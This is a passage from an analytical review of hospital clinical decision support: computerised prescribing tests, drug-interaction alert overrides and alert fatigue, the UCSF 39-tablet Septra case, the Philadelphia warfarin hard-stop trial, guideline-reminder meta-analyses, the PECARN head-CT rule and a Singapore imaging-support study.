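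In the first tests, at 214 hospitals between June 2008 and January 2010, computerised prescribing systems missed half of the routine errors and a third of the potentially fatal ones (Leapfrog Group, 2010). Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that the average score rose from 53.9% to 65.6%. Simple checks, such as those for allergies and excessive single doses, scored 85.6%, but checks that had to combine the order with a diagnosis, a laboratory result or the patient's age scored only 46.1%.

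Co and colleagues put recent scores at about 75%, so the average hospital still misses about one in four of the test's dangerous orders. Leapfrog's 2026 standard is lower than that average, requiring a hospital's system to warn about at least 60% of the test errors, so a hospital can meet it and still miss up to four in ten. The hospital must also enter at least 85% of inpatient drug orders by computer. The share of hospitals that met Leapfrog's standard rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025.

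The gap comes mostly from how hospitals set up the software. When Co and colleagues tested Medi-Span, a widely used drug database, with every warning switched on, it scored 94%. Hospitals using Medi-Span averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores from 24.2% to 100%, and flagged an average of 81.2% of potentially fatal orders. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in this conclusion, but results from 2024 also support it. Two health systems each used a single record system and a single drug database in all their hospitals, yet scores ranged from 69% to 93% among the 17 hospitals of one and from 26% to 89% among the 16 hospitals of the other.

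Doctors override most of the warnings they see, which gives hospitals a reason to switch warnings off. The Leapfrog score mainly measures sensitivity, so a hospital can raise it by warning about almost everything, and a high score does not show that a system's warnings are worth reading. In a report to the federal government, Bates (2019) found that hospitals whose systems wrongly warned about more than one of the test's nuisance orders scored about 3% higher overall.

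The link between the score and patient harm is also uncertain. Co and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which each 5% increase in score went with a 43% lower rate of preventable adverse drug events. If the software caused all of that difference, the rise in the average score between 2009 and 2018 would have cut these events by more than two thirds, which is hard to believe. Well-run hospitals probably configure their software better and also harm fewer patients for other reasons.

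### What the randomised trials add

Most of the evidence so far compares different periods or different hospitals. In *Meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials of electronic health interventions to reduce medication errors*, Colin, Octaviany and colleagues (2025) pooled only randomised trials. They found 12 and removed three outliers because the results varied so much. In the remaining nine, the risk of a medication error was 15% lower with the electronic intervention (confidence interval 6% to 23% lower).

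Removing outliers after seeing the results makes a pooled estimate look more precise than it is. Here it also made the estimated benefit smaller, since all 12 trials together gave a 30% reduction. Even with only the nine remaining trials, Colin and colleagues estimated that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a 34% reduction to a 9% increase.

The trials also tested very different things, including insulin dose calculators, barcode checks when dispensing, prompts to prescribe statins and an online course for doctors. Only one of the 12, a stepped-wedge trial in Australia, compared a hospital's electronic medication system with handwritten drug charts. The 15% is therefore an average over many kinds of software and a weak guide to what order entry achieves on its own.

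Only two of the nine trials measured adverse drug events. Their combined result was a 23% lower risk, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 10% higher. That range includes both no effect and the 17% fall in preventable injuries that Bates and colleagues reported in 1998.

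## Drug-interaction warnings and alert fatigue

The Leapfrog tests check whether prescribing software misses dangerous orders. With drug interactions, the more common complaint is that the software warns too often. Doctors override most interaction warnings, and researchers usually attribute this to alert fatigue, though few have said how they would recognise it. The warnings change some prescriptions, but randomised trials have not shown that they reduce harm to patients.

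### Why interaction checkers warn so often

An interaction checker looks up pairs of drugs in a table. Specialist publishers compile these tables and grade each pair by severity. *Incidence, burden, and associated factors of severe potential drug–drug interactions* (2026) describes the grades in the Lexi-Interact table, which run from A (no known interaction) through C (monitor the patient) and D (consider changing the treatment) to X (avoid the combination). When a doctor orders a drug, the software pairs it with every drug already on the patient's list and warns if any pair has a high enough grade.

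Interaction software can look up a pair of drugs by name alone, but the danger to a particular patient also depends on factors such as the doses, how long the patient takes both drugs, and laboratory or heart test results. For example, many drugs lengthen the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical recovery after each beat, and a long interval is a risk factor for cardiac arrest. The software can grade a pair of these drugs as high-severity even if the patient's heart tracing was normal that morning.

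*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) examined drug-interaction warnings at University Hospitals Leuven, a 1,995-bed teaching hospital in Belgium. The hospital had already done more than many others to limit its warnings. A group of doctors and pharmacists had sorted the publisher's drug pairs into three tiers, and only the top tier, "very severe", required the doctor to type a reason and confirm it with a password. But the software searched for interacting drugs up to seven days before and after each new order, so it could warn about two drugs that the patient would never take at the same time.

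In two years the hospital's doctors received 38,409 "very severe" warnings, about one for every 110 prescriptions, and overrode 88.2% of them. Half of the warnings were about two anticoagulants (drugs that prevent blood clots), and doctors usually overrode these because they were replacing one with the other. Almost a third were about two drugs that lengthen the QT interval. For these, doctors often answered that the patient's interval was normal or that they were already monitoring it. Pharmacists later reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and saw no need to act on 96.8% of them.

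Two kinds of drug pair thus caused more than 80% of the top-tier warnings, and many of these warnings would not have appeared if the software had used the drugs' stop dates and the latest ECG. Hospitals that buy ready-made decision support tend to get generic rules of this kind. According to the AHRQ review, the pioneering systems of the 1990s were built in-house and fitted to local patients, whereas most current ones come from vendors.

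### Override rates

*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) covers 34 studies from the United States, Europe and Asia. In these studies, doctors overrode 55% to 98% of interaction warnings. The rate was 91% in the largest study, which covered ten American sites and more than three million warnings.

Two newer reviews pooled override rates across studies. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) estimated a rate of 90% from 16 articles (confidence interval 85% to 95%). *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) included 44 studies and estimated 79.8% (interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

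Neither number is a good forecast for a particular hospital. In the 2024 review, almost all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. Villa Zapata and colleagues suggest that these differences come from how studies define an override, how software displays the warnings, and which interactions hospitals consider important enough to show. The rate also varies within one hospital. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* includes a Korean study in which doctors overrode 94% of interaction warnings in the emergency department and 57% on general wards.

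The most common reasons doctors enter for overriding a warning, such as "will monitor" and "patient has tolerated this combination before", are little evidence of whether they considered it. The same was true of the drug-allergy alerts in Birmingham.

### Why a high override rate does not prove alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that doctors no longer respond to important warnings they would once have responded to, because they have seen too many unimportant ones. An override rate cannot show this, because doctors who read every warning carefully would still override nearly all of them if nearly all were irrelevant. The pharmacists' reviews in Leuven suggest that irrelevant warnings account for a large part of the override rate there.

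In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked at how researchers measure alert fatigue. They expected to find a standard measure in systematic reviews, which have to state their definitions. Only one of the 22 reviews they included gave an operational definition, meaning an explicit criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Twelve reviews reported the number of alerts, ten reported the override rate, and only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

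Ray and colleagues argue that doctors with alert fatigue would dismiss all kinds of alert at similar rates. They cite a study of outpatient prescribing, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, in which doctors overrode between 24% and 85% of alerts, depending on the type. The doctors overrode 60% of interaction warnings, and reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate. The doctors may have been underestimating the danger of interactions in particular. If so, stating the danger more clearly would help more than showing fewer warnings, and removing warnings could cause doctors to miss real interactions.

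Judgments of whether an override is appropriate are unreliable. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) covered interaction warnings in primary care over the same three years, with several of the same researchers, and its reviewers judged 68.2% of overrides appropriate. Reviewers within one study usually agree closely, so the gap between 12% and 68% probably comes from differences in the criteria and in the warnings sampled.

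Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences such as a seasonal rise in workload. An appropriate response may be an override or a changed order, depending on the patient. This is a better definition than a high override rate because it measures a decline and does not count sensible overrides as failures, but nobody has validated it yet. Earlier studies found no consistent relationship between the number of alerts and how often doctors accept them, so it is uncertain how well the measure will track alert volume.

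The measure can also mislead when researchers apply it to all alerts together. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a system of non-interruptive medication alerts in which only 7.3% of alerts were clinically appropriate, so a doctor who ignored every alert would have responded appropriately more than 90% of the time. Doctors responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts. Close to two-thirds of those responses, equal to about 4% of all alerts, were to appropriate alerts. Doctors therefore mishandled roughly half of the appropriate alerts.

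Researchers would do better to track responses to the important alerts only, though these are few, so a decline would take a long time to detect. A baseline is also hard to find, because doctors at a hospital that has run interaction warnings for 15 years may have tired of them long before anyone starts measuring. A newly installed system or a group of newly arrived junior doctors would give a cleaner baseline.

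### Thirty-nine tablets in San Francisco

The best-known case that doctors attribute to alert fatigue involved a warning about a dose, not an interaction. In 2013, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he was supposed to take one tablet of the antibiotic Septra but received 39, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016).

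In a short talk, *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF who wrote a book about the case, explains how it started. By his account, the doctor did not notice that the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight instead of milligrams. With that setting, the software multiplies whatever the doctor types by the patient's weight, so a boy weighing about 38.5 kg would be prescribed 38.5 times the normal dose. The doctor and the pharmacist each got an overdose warning and dismissed it.

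The nurse who received the tablets thought the dose looked large. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, but instead scanned the barcode on the first tablet (The World, 2016). The scan confirmed that the order was for 39 tablets, and she wondered whether the boy was in a research study. He swallowed them all, and staff discovered the error when he complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling all over. Hours after taking the tablets, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

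The warning was correct and reached two people in time for them to stop the order, but neither did. Wachter blames the volume of other warnings. In one month, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 alerts and its pharmacists 160,000, more than 5,000 a day. He thinks unnecessary alerts are dangerous because they make people less likely to notice necessary ones.

One case cannot show that the volume of alerts caused the two dismissals, although it is hard to imagine a pharmacist knowingly approving 39 tablets. The nurse's part has more to do with automation bias. A barcode scan checks only that the tablet matches the order, so it will confirm a wrong order too. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter said that patients are far safer with computers than without them, and he does not conclude that hospitals should go back to paper.

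Software could also have blocked the error outright. No patient needs 39 tablets of Septra at once, so a hard stop at, say, ten times the usual dose would rarely delay proper treatment. Drug interactions seldom have such a clear limit, because many patients have good reasons to take both drugs.

### A blocked order in Philadelphia

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested what happens when software blocks an interacting pair of drugs. They chose warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that the San Francisco patient received. Taking both makes bleeding much more likely. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was one of the very few interactions that researchers had shown to matter, so it was a favourable test for a strong alert.

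The trial randomised 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals between August 2006 and February 2007. In one group, a "nearly hard stop" in the software blocked the second of two interacting drugs unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both. The control group kept the hospitals' existing practice, which relied on a pharmacist to intervene. The ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block was so obviously effective that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

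The main outcome was how often clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of a warning. This happened after 57.2% of warnings with the block (111 of 194) and 13.5% without it (20 of 148). At the control group's rate, it would have happened after about 26 of the 194 warnings in the blocked group.

The board then stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the blocked group had to wait for a drug they needed promptly, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm.

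That is one recognised delay for about every 49 blocked orders, or for every 21 extra orders that clinicians abandoned. The published results don't include the number of bleeds the block prevented, so they don't show whether its benefit outweighed the delays. The main measure doesn't show this either, because a clinician who gave up on a drug that the patient urgently needed counted as a success, just like one who found a safer alternative.

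The Philadelphia hospitals later chose a gentler approach, in which ordering both drugs triggers a call from a pharmacist. About 300 of their patients a year still receive the combination, sometimes for good reason, as with some patients who have HIV.

### Effects on prescribing and on patients

*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reviewed randomised trials and prospective cohort studies that compared care with and without interaction checking. Nearly every prescribing system now includes an interaction checker, but the review found only eight studies from 35 years of research, seven of them randomised, with 43,413 patients in total.

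The warnings modestly changed prescribing (odds ratio 2.08, confidence interval 1.01 to 4.27). If doctors without warnings avoided a risky pair 10% of the time, an odds ratio of 2.08 would raise that to about 19%. The interval only just excludes no effect. Harmful interactions did not fall significantly (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.56 to 1.34), and the interval is compatible with anything from a reduction of almost half to an increase of a third.

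Deaths were rare, at 0.14% with the warnings and 0.07% without. The first rate is twice the second, though Holbrook and colleagues call them similar. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.88 to 4.29. If the groups were of equal size and every study recorded deaths, there would have been about 30 deaths with the warnings and 15 without. That is too few to establish or rule out that the warnings cause deaths.

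*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025), a review from the same year, is much more favourable. It covers 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing, and prescribing improved in 58 of them (84%). Eleven studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. The review concludes that hospitals should continue to invest in these systems.

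The two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The favourable one covers every kind of prescribing alert, and interaction warnings were among the least successful:

| Type of alert | Studies that found better prescribing |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 4 of 4 |
| Drug not on the hospital's preferred list | 8 of 9 |
| Dose outside the usual range | 6 of 7 |
| Drug unsuitable given a laboratory result | 9 of 11 |
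| Drug interaction | 5 of 10 |
| Drug unsuitable given another illness | 4 of 8 |

The study designs also differ. In the favourable review, 56 of the 69 studies were before-and-after comparisons or analyses of trends over time, and only 12 of those 56 allowed for seasonal changes. Prescribing improved in 89% of the 56 studies but in only 62% of the 13 randomised trials. Counting favourable studies also ignores the size of each effect, and it exaggerates the benefit if researchers are more likely to publish good results. The Philadelphia trial counts as a success for prescribing in this review, even though the ethics board stopped it.

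Even so, both reviews found that warnings can change what doctors prescribe. They disagree about whether warnings help patients, and the small number of preventable injuries explains much of that disagreement. In one study that Villa Zapata and colleagues cite, adverse drug events followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. The difference, about five events per 100 inappropriate overrides, is a rough estimate of how many events better responses to warnings could prevent.

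At Leuven, doctors overrode 882 of every 1,000 "very severe" warnings, and the pharmacists' reviews suggest that about 28 of those overrides needed correcting. Under the estimate above, correcting all 28 would prevent one or two adverse events. This result is only illustrative because the figures come from different hospitals, but a trial would need a very large number of patients to detect an effect of that size. An alert that adjusts the dose for someone with failing kidneys has a better chance of showing a benefit, because it reaches a patient whose test results already show a problem.

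### Ways of reducing the warnings

The AHRQ reviewers found moderate evidence that improved or targeted medication alerts reduce adverse drug events. They rated the evidence for decision support in general lower, so improving warnings seems worthwhile. The quality of the evidence varies widely among the methods hospitals have tried.

Most hospitals begin by grading warnings into severity tiers and interrupting doctors only for the worst. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a comparison of two hospitals by Paterno and colleagues. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings where the software separated them by severity, compared with 34% where it did not. The comparison was not randomised, and a rate of exactly 100% suggests that the software may not have let doctors refuse. If so, the result is better evidence about blocking orders than about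 tiers. At Leuven, where doctors could override top-tier warnings, they accepted 11.8% of them. A tier helps only if its warnings are usually right, and drug experts often disagree about which interactions are severe.

**Switching off irrelevant warnings.** The best evidence for any of these methods comes from a stepped-wedge trial by Bakker and colleagues in nine Dutch intensive care units, which *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) includes as an example. The researchers limited the warnings to interactions that pose a high risk in intensive care. Among 9,887 patients, the number of high-risk combinations that staff gave fell by 26%, from 35.6 to 26.2 per 1,000 drug administrations. After adjustment for differences between the units and their patients, the fall was 12% (interval 5% to 18%).

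The trial doesn't isolate the benefit of removing warnings, because only five of the nine units had interaction warnings beforehand. In the other four, the new system may have helped simply by introducing warnings. The main result is also a process measure rather than a patient outcome, although *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* lists a shorter stay in intensive care among the trial's benefits. Still, a shorter list of warnings led to safer prescribing in a randomised comparison, which contradicts the fear that fewer warnings must lead to more prescriptions of dangerous combinations.

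A warning that doctors usually dismiss can still be correct for some patients, which complicates Wachter's advice to delete any alert that people always dismiss. Leuven's doctors dismissed 92.2% of the warnings about two anticoagulants, but when pharmacists reviewed 8,159 of those overrides, they found 88 patients who really were on both drugs, and the doctors accepted the pharmacists' advice in every case. Deleting the warning would have removed the prompt for those reviews. Matching the search window to the drugs would have removed most of the false warnings and kept the real ones.

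**Patient-specific filtering.** Software can also check the patient's results before it warns. Graafsma and colleagues describe decision rules that suppress interaction warnings according to context, so that doctors saw fewer warnings and a larger share of them were correct. Showing doctors the context instead of using it to suppress warnings has worked less well. In a randomised trial in Indiana, Duke and colleagues added such information to interaction warnings for high-risk patients, but prescribing did not improve and doctors overrode 84% of the warnings.

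Filters also depend on complete records. A rule that hides the QT warning when the interval is normal must still show it when the patient has not had an ECG. Leuven's pharmacists intervened in 146 cases involving two QT-prolonging drugs because the interval was either too long or missing from the record.

Graafsma and colleagues found ten studies up to May 2023 that used machine learning or similar methods to improve hospital medication alerts. The positive predictive value of the alerts ranged from 9% to 100%. Only two of the ten systems went into hospital practice, and nobody had tested any of them at another hospital.

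Some of these models predict whether a doctor will override a warning, so that the hospital can hide the ones the doctor would dismiss anyway. Data are plentiful because every past override is a training example, and one American study used almost 3.5 million alerts. But if tired doctors have been dismissing important warnings, the model will learn to hide those too, and the override rate will fall as though the system had improved. Training on expert judgements of which warnings mattered would avoid this, but would provide far fewer examples.

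Other models flag orders that are unusual for the kind of patient, without using interaction tables. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes one of them, MedAware, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. It generated almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's rule-based system. Its alerts were five times as likely to be clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescribing. If the eightfold figure is a rate per alert, as the relevance figure seems to be, MedAware's alerts led to only about a twelfth as many prescribing changes in total.

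That could still be a good result, since doctors had so few alerts to read, but it means the model cannot simply replace the rules. In a study at two medical centres in Boston, the older system would not have generated 68.2% of MedAware's alerts, so the two kinds of software mostly catch different errors. At Sheba, the model ran alongside the ordinary warnings, so doctors got better alerts from it but still received the old ones.

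**Pharmacist review.** Leuven's pharmacists reviewed the overridden warnings and contacted the doctor about 3.2% of them. Doctors accepted 79.2% of this advice, compared with 11.8% of the original warnings. The whole service, which also checked other kinds of prescription, took half of one full-time post. The pharmacists did their reviews once a day, except on Sundays. That is too slow for an emergency department, where many patients receive their drugs and go home within hours.

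## Guideline reminders in pooled trials and in emergency imaging

Drug warnings aim to stop unsafe orders, while other decision support prompts doctors to follow clinical guidelines, for example by giving a vaccine, ordering a test or completing the set of early treatments for sepsis. In pooled trials, these reminders produce a small average gain in recommended care, though a minority of trials report much larger gains that researchers cannot yet explain. Emergency departments have tried the same approach to reduce unnecessary scans and X-rays, with small effects or none.

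### The average gain

The meta-analysis by Kwan and colleagues covered 108 studies with 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the control groups, whose doctors worked without the software, a median of 39.4% of patients received that care. Of 100 typical patients, about 39 would therefore get the care without decision support and 45 with it, while 55 would still not get it. Doctors would have to use the software for about 17 patients for one more to receive the care (13 to 25, using the ends of the confidence interval).

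The gain was similar across types of care, at 4.4 points for prescribing, 5.9 for vaccination, 6.8 for ordering tests and 7.1 for documentation. Counting only the most improved measure in each trial, a deliberately generous method, raised the average to 8.5 points.

In *What I have learned about clinical decision support systems*, Kwan writes that the team's previous 2010 review found typical gains of less than 5 points. The number of trials almost quadrupled over the next decade, but the core findings hardly changed.

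Thirty trials also reported clinical endpoints, including blood pressure and cholesterol targets, bleeding, blood clots in the lungs, readmission and death. The median gain was 0.3 percentage points, or three more patients per 1,000 with a good result. The middle half of the trials ranged from 0.7 points worse to 1.9 points better. Among the trials that measured blood pressure directly, the lower (diastolic) reading fell by a median of 1 mm Hg and the upper (systolic) reading rose by 1 mm Hg, which looks like no effect.

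A result this small is roughly what we would expect from the process gain. If the recommended care spares one patient in ten a bad outcome, as in the invented example in the first section, giving it to 5.8 more patients per 100 would prevent about 0.6 bad outcomes per 100. Many recommended measures help fewer than one patient in ten, so the reminders could be working as intended.

### Why nobody can explain the best trials

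A quarter of the trials reported gains of at least 10 points, and the largest gain was 62 points. Kwan and colleagues estimated that 76% of the variation between trials was not due to chance, so some systems worked much better than others.

To find out why, they used meta-regression, which tests whether trials that share a characteristic tend to have larger effects. They examined 28 characteristics, 18 of the software and ten of the study. A few design features were associated with larger gains when the researchers tested them one at a time, but none remained in the final model. With 28 comparisons, one or two would look significant by chance.

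Two characteristics of the setting remained associated with larger gains. Gains were 13.6 points larger in trials in children than in other trials, and 3.2 points larger in trials where few patients had been receiving the recommended care. But only nine trials were in children, and many of those took place at large university centres with mature computer systems. Accounting for both characteristics left the unexplained variation essentially unchanged.

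Some characteristics were too rare to test properly. Only seven trials reported that developers had consulted the software's users, and the estimated effect of doing so ranged from 7.3 points worse to 7.5 points better. Trials seldom recorded other factors that probably matter, such as the number of alerts per visit, doctors' workload and training, and local safety culture. Only 19 of the 129 trials mentioned alert fatigue in their design.

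The cause may also lie in the problem the hospital was trying to solve. A reminder can help a doctor who has forgotten something, but it does little for one who has a reason to act differently. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a pop-up that lists the approved uses of a broad-spectrum antibiotic. It doesn't address the ordering doctor's main worry, which is that a very sick patient will get worse. They suspect that hospitals often choose decision support because it is easy to install. If so, the trials mix problems that reminders can fix with problems they can't, and a list of software features would not separate the two.

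Kwan describes introducing these systems as largely "a game of trial and error" and expects machine learning to face the same limit, because its output reaches doctors through the same kind of notification. That expectation is reasonable for a model that only triggers a reminder, but less certain for one that gives doctors information they lack, since guideline reminders mostly concern care they already know about.

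*How effective are clinical decision support systems?* (Sarkar and Samal, 2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, accepted the main result but pointed out that including only randomised and quasi-randomised trials (the latter allocate patients by an arbitrary rule, such as odd and even record numbers) might have excluded innovative systems, because some hospitals can't randomise or their staff won't accept it. This is a fair criticism of the review's coverage, but adding weaker designs would probably have made the average look better without making it more accurate. Non-randomised studies of prescribing alerts gave more favourable results than the randomised trials did.

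### Newer pooled estimates

More recent reviews have pooled narrower groups of studies, and their results disagree widely.

*Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence to anticoagulant guidelines* covers patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. In nine randomised trials with 25,573 patients, those whose doctors had decision support were 1.06 times as likely to receive an anticoagulant (interval 0.98 to 1.14), so there may have been no effect. The review also reports an 89% lower risk of strokes and other clots with decision support. That is hard to believe, because decision support could prevent clots only by changing treatment, and prescribing barely changed. The result more likely comes from a few events in one or two trials.

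For respiratory infections, where the aim is usually to prescribe less, *Effectiveness of decision support tools on reducing antibiotic use* combined 16 studies and found 10% less antibiotic prescribing (interval 5% to 15%). Interventions shorter than 24 months reduced prescribing by 14%, while longer ones showed no effect (risk ratio 1.00, interval 0.96 to 1.04). Doctors may stop responding to a reminder after a year or two, but this compares different studies rather than the same doctors over time.

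The most favourable estimate comes from surgery. *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care* pooled seven studies with 97,233 patients and found that the odds of following guidelines were 3.24 times as high with decision support (interval 2.02 to 5.21). That effect would raise recommended care from the 39.4% baseline in Kwan and colleagues' trials to about 68%. But 99% of the variation between the seven studies' results was not due to chance, so the average poorly predicts the effect at any particular hospital.

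### A rule for children with head injuries

Reminders are harder to use well for imaging than for vaccination, because the aim is usually to persuade a doctor not to order a scan. In Kwan and colleagues' analysis, systems meant to reduce unnecessary care gained 4 points less than those meant to increase recommended care.

Head injuries in children show why doctors order too many scans. *Quality Improvement in Pediatric Head Trauma with PECARN Rules Implementation* (Atabaki, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) reports that American children under 15 make close to 500,000 emergency visits a year for brain injury, and that doctors differ considerably in how often they order a CT scan. A scan shows bleeding in the brain quickly. But serious injuries are uncommon after a minor blow, and the radiation can cause fatal cancers, with the youngest children at greatest risk, as Nigrovic and Kuppermann (2019)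 explain.

The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of American emergency departments, published a rule for this decision in 2009, based on data from more than 42,000 children. It estimates the risk of a clinically important brain injury, defined as one that causes death, needs brain surgery, requires a breathing tube for more than 24 hours or keeps the child in hospital for at least two nights. It applies to children under 18 who arrive within a day of the injury and are fully or almost fully alert. The doctor first separates children under two from older ones, then checks for high-risk signs and, if there are none, for intermediate-risk signs.

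| Signs present | Under 2 years | 2 years and over | Risk of important injury | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Altered mental state, or a skull fracture that the doctor can feel | Altered mental state, or signs of a fracture at the base of the skull | More than 4% | CT scan |
| Intermediate | Swelling on the side or back of the scalp, loss of consciousness for 5 seconds or more, a severe accident, or a parent's report of unusual behaviour | Any loss of consciousness, vomiting, a severe headache, or a severe accident | About 0.9% | Observation or CT scan |
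| None of these | | | Below 0.02% under 2 years, below 0.05% from 2 years | No CT scan |

Under the PECARN rule, a four-year-old who fell off a chair, is fully alert and has vomited once has no high-risk sign and one intermediate sign, so the rule leaves open whether to scan. *Validation of Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) rule in children* describes how two Korean hospitals handled children's head injuries from 2015. The doctor entered the child's age, symptoms and signs into a program that calculated the risk. Children at high risk had a scan. At intermediate risk, the doctor discussed the choice with the parents, and at low risk the doctor explained to them why a scan was not advisable.

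The network checked the rule on another 8,627 children, 88 of whom had an important injury. According to *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury*, sensitivity was 100% for children under two and 96.8% for older children. The rule missed two injuries among almost 4,900 children it would have spared a scan, and neither child needed brain surgery, so it is good at identifying children who don't need a scan. It is poor at identifying those who do, because its specificity was only 54% to 58% and just over 2% of the children with any sign on the list had an important injury.

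Later studies in other hospitals have been reassuring but included few injured children. In the French study *Validation of the PECARN clinical decision rule for children*, with 1,499 children, the rule's sensitivity was 100%, but the confidence interval ran from 66.4% to 100%, which corresponds to only nine injured children. The Italian guidelines list two more studies, with 19 and 21 injured children, and the rule missed none of them either.

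### The rule built into emergency records

Between November 2011 and June 2014, researchers tested software based on the rule in five paediatric and eight general emergency departments. The software showed doctors the child's estimated risk of an important brain injury and a recommendation about CT. One department of each type served as a control, and the researchers did not assign departments at random. They analysed 16,635 children at the sites with the software and 2,394 at the control sites.

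Children at very low risk were the clearest target, because a scan is almost never worthwhile for them. Four paediatric departments used the software. After adjustment for trends over time, the share of these children who were scanned fell by 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points at two departments and by 0.8 to 1.5 points at the other two, though the smaller falls could be due to chance. The general departments showed no consistent fall.

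The best of these results is equivalent to 37 fewer scans per 1,000 very-low-risk children. Each child's risk of an important injury is at most 1 in 2,000, so the chance that any of those 37 had one is below 2%. This supports the researchers' description of the reductions as safe.

The effect was small partly because doctors already avoided most needless scans. At the general departments that received the software, only 2.1% to 4.0% of very-low-risk children were scanned before it was introduced. The rule was published in 2009, so interested doctors could have learned it without the software. At the control general department, which did not have the software, the rate fell from 7.1% to 2.6%, a larger drop than at any department that did. If the control department had installed the software, a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the software with that drop.

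Children with a single intermediate sign offered more room for improvement, because about a quarter of them had a scan. In a separate analysis of 3,859 of these children, scanning fell from 24.2% to 21.6% at the departments with the software but did not fall at the control sites. After adjustment, the odds of a scan at the departments with the software were 0.73 times as high as before (interval 0.60 to 0.88). This is better evidence that the software changed decisions, and it comes from children for whom the rule leaves the choice to the doctor. For them, a specific estimate of the child's risk may be more useful than a reminder of a rule the doctor already follows.

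Kwan and colleagues' criteria would have excluded this trial because it was not randomised, and Sarkar and Samal worried about losing studies of this kind. Its gains were smaller than the 6.8-point average for test ordering in the pooled trials.

### A separate website in Singapore

In *Implementation science-guided rollout of a standalone radiology clinical decision support system*, Tay, Hou and colleagues (2026) introduced software to reduce unnecessary X-rays of the neck and lower back in the emergency department of Singapore General Hospital, which sees about 128,660 patients a year. Lower back pain without warning signs, such as suspected cancer or infection, usually needs no X-ray.

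Tay, Foley and colleagues (2025) explained in the study's protocol, *Clinical decision support system impact on diagnostic imaging appropriateness and value-driven outcomes*, that the study chose junior doctors because they order most of these X-rays. An earlier audit had found that 36.2% of lower-back X-rays in the department were inappropriate, so it had plenty of room to improve, unlike the American departments with the PECARN software.

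To prepare, the team interviewed doctors about what would put them off using the software, adapted international guidelines to local patients and got the hospital's medical board to approve them. They also replaced drop-down menus with tick boxes and tested the screens with senior doctors. But the software could not connect to the hospital's records, so a doctor had to log in to a separate website, create a case and enter the clinical details, leaving out the patient's exact date of birth for privacy. The site then displayed a green or red light, which the doctor was free to ignore.

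The study compared 23 doctors who received the software in September 2025 with 17 who had joined the department earlier and never received it. Two auditors judged all 1,348 X-rays that these doctors ordered before and after September 2025, and they agreed almost perfectly.

| | Without the software (17 doctors) | With the software (23 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays examined | 593 | 755 |
| Median share appropriate, first period | 70.0% | 70.0% |
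| Median share appropriate, second period | 70.0% | 63.2% |

The fall in the software group could easily be chance. After adjustment for age and other differences between patients, the odds of an appropriate X-ray changed by a factor of 0.66 relative to the other group (interval 0.38 to 1.16). The study was designed to detect a 10-point improvement, which from a starting point of 70% would mean multiplying the odds by about 1.7. That is well above the interval, so a large benefit from the software, introduced in this way, is unlikely.

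The comparison has weaknesses. Ten of the 17 doctors without the software were locums, and none of the 23 with it were. The software group also used it for only two months, which may be too short for a habit to form.

Low uptake is the most obvious reason for the result. In a survey afterwards, 11 of the 23 doctors (47.8%) had adopted the system, even though the team had announced an audit, sent email reminders and prompted doctors in group chats. Nobody tracked how often each doctor opened the site, so the share of X-ray orders that the software checked may have been much lower.

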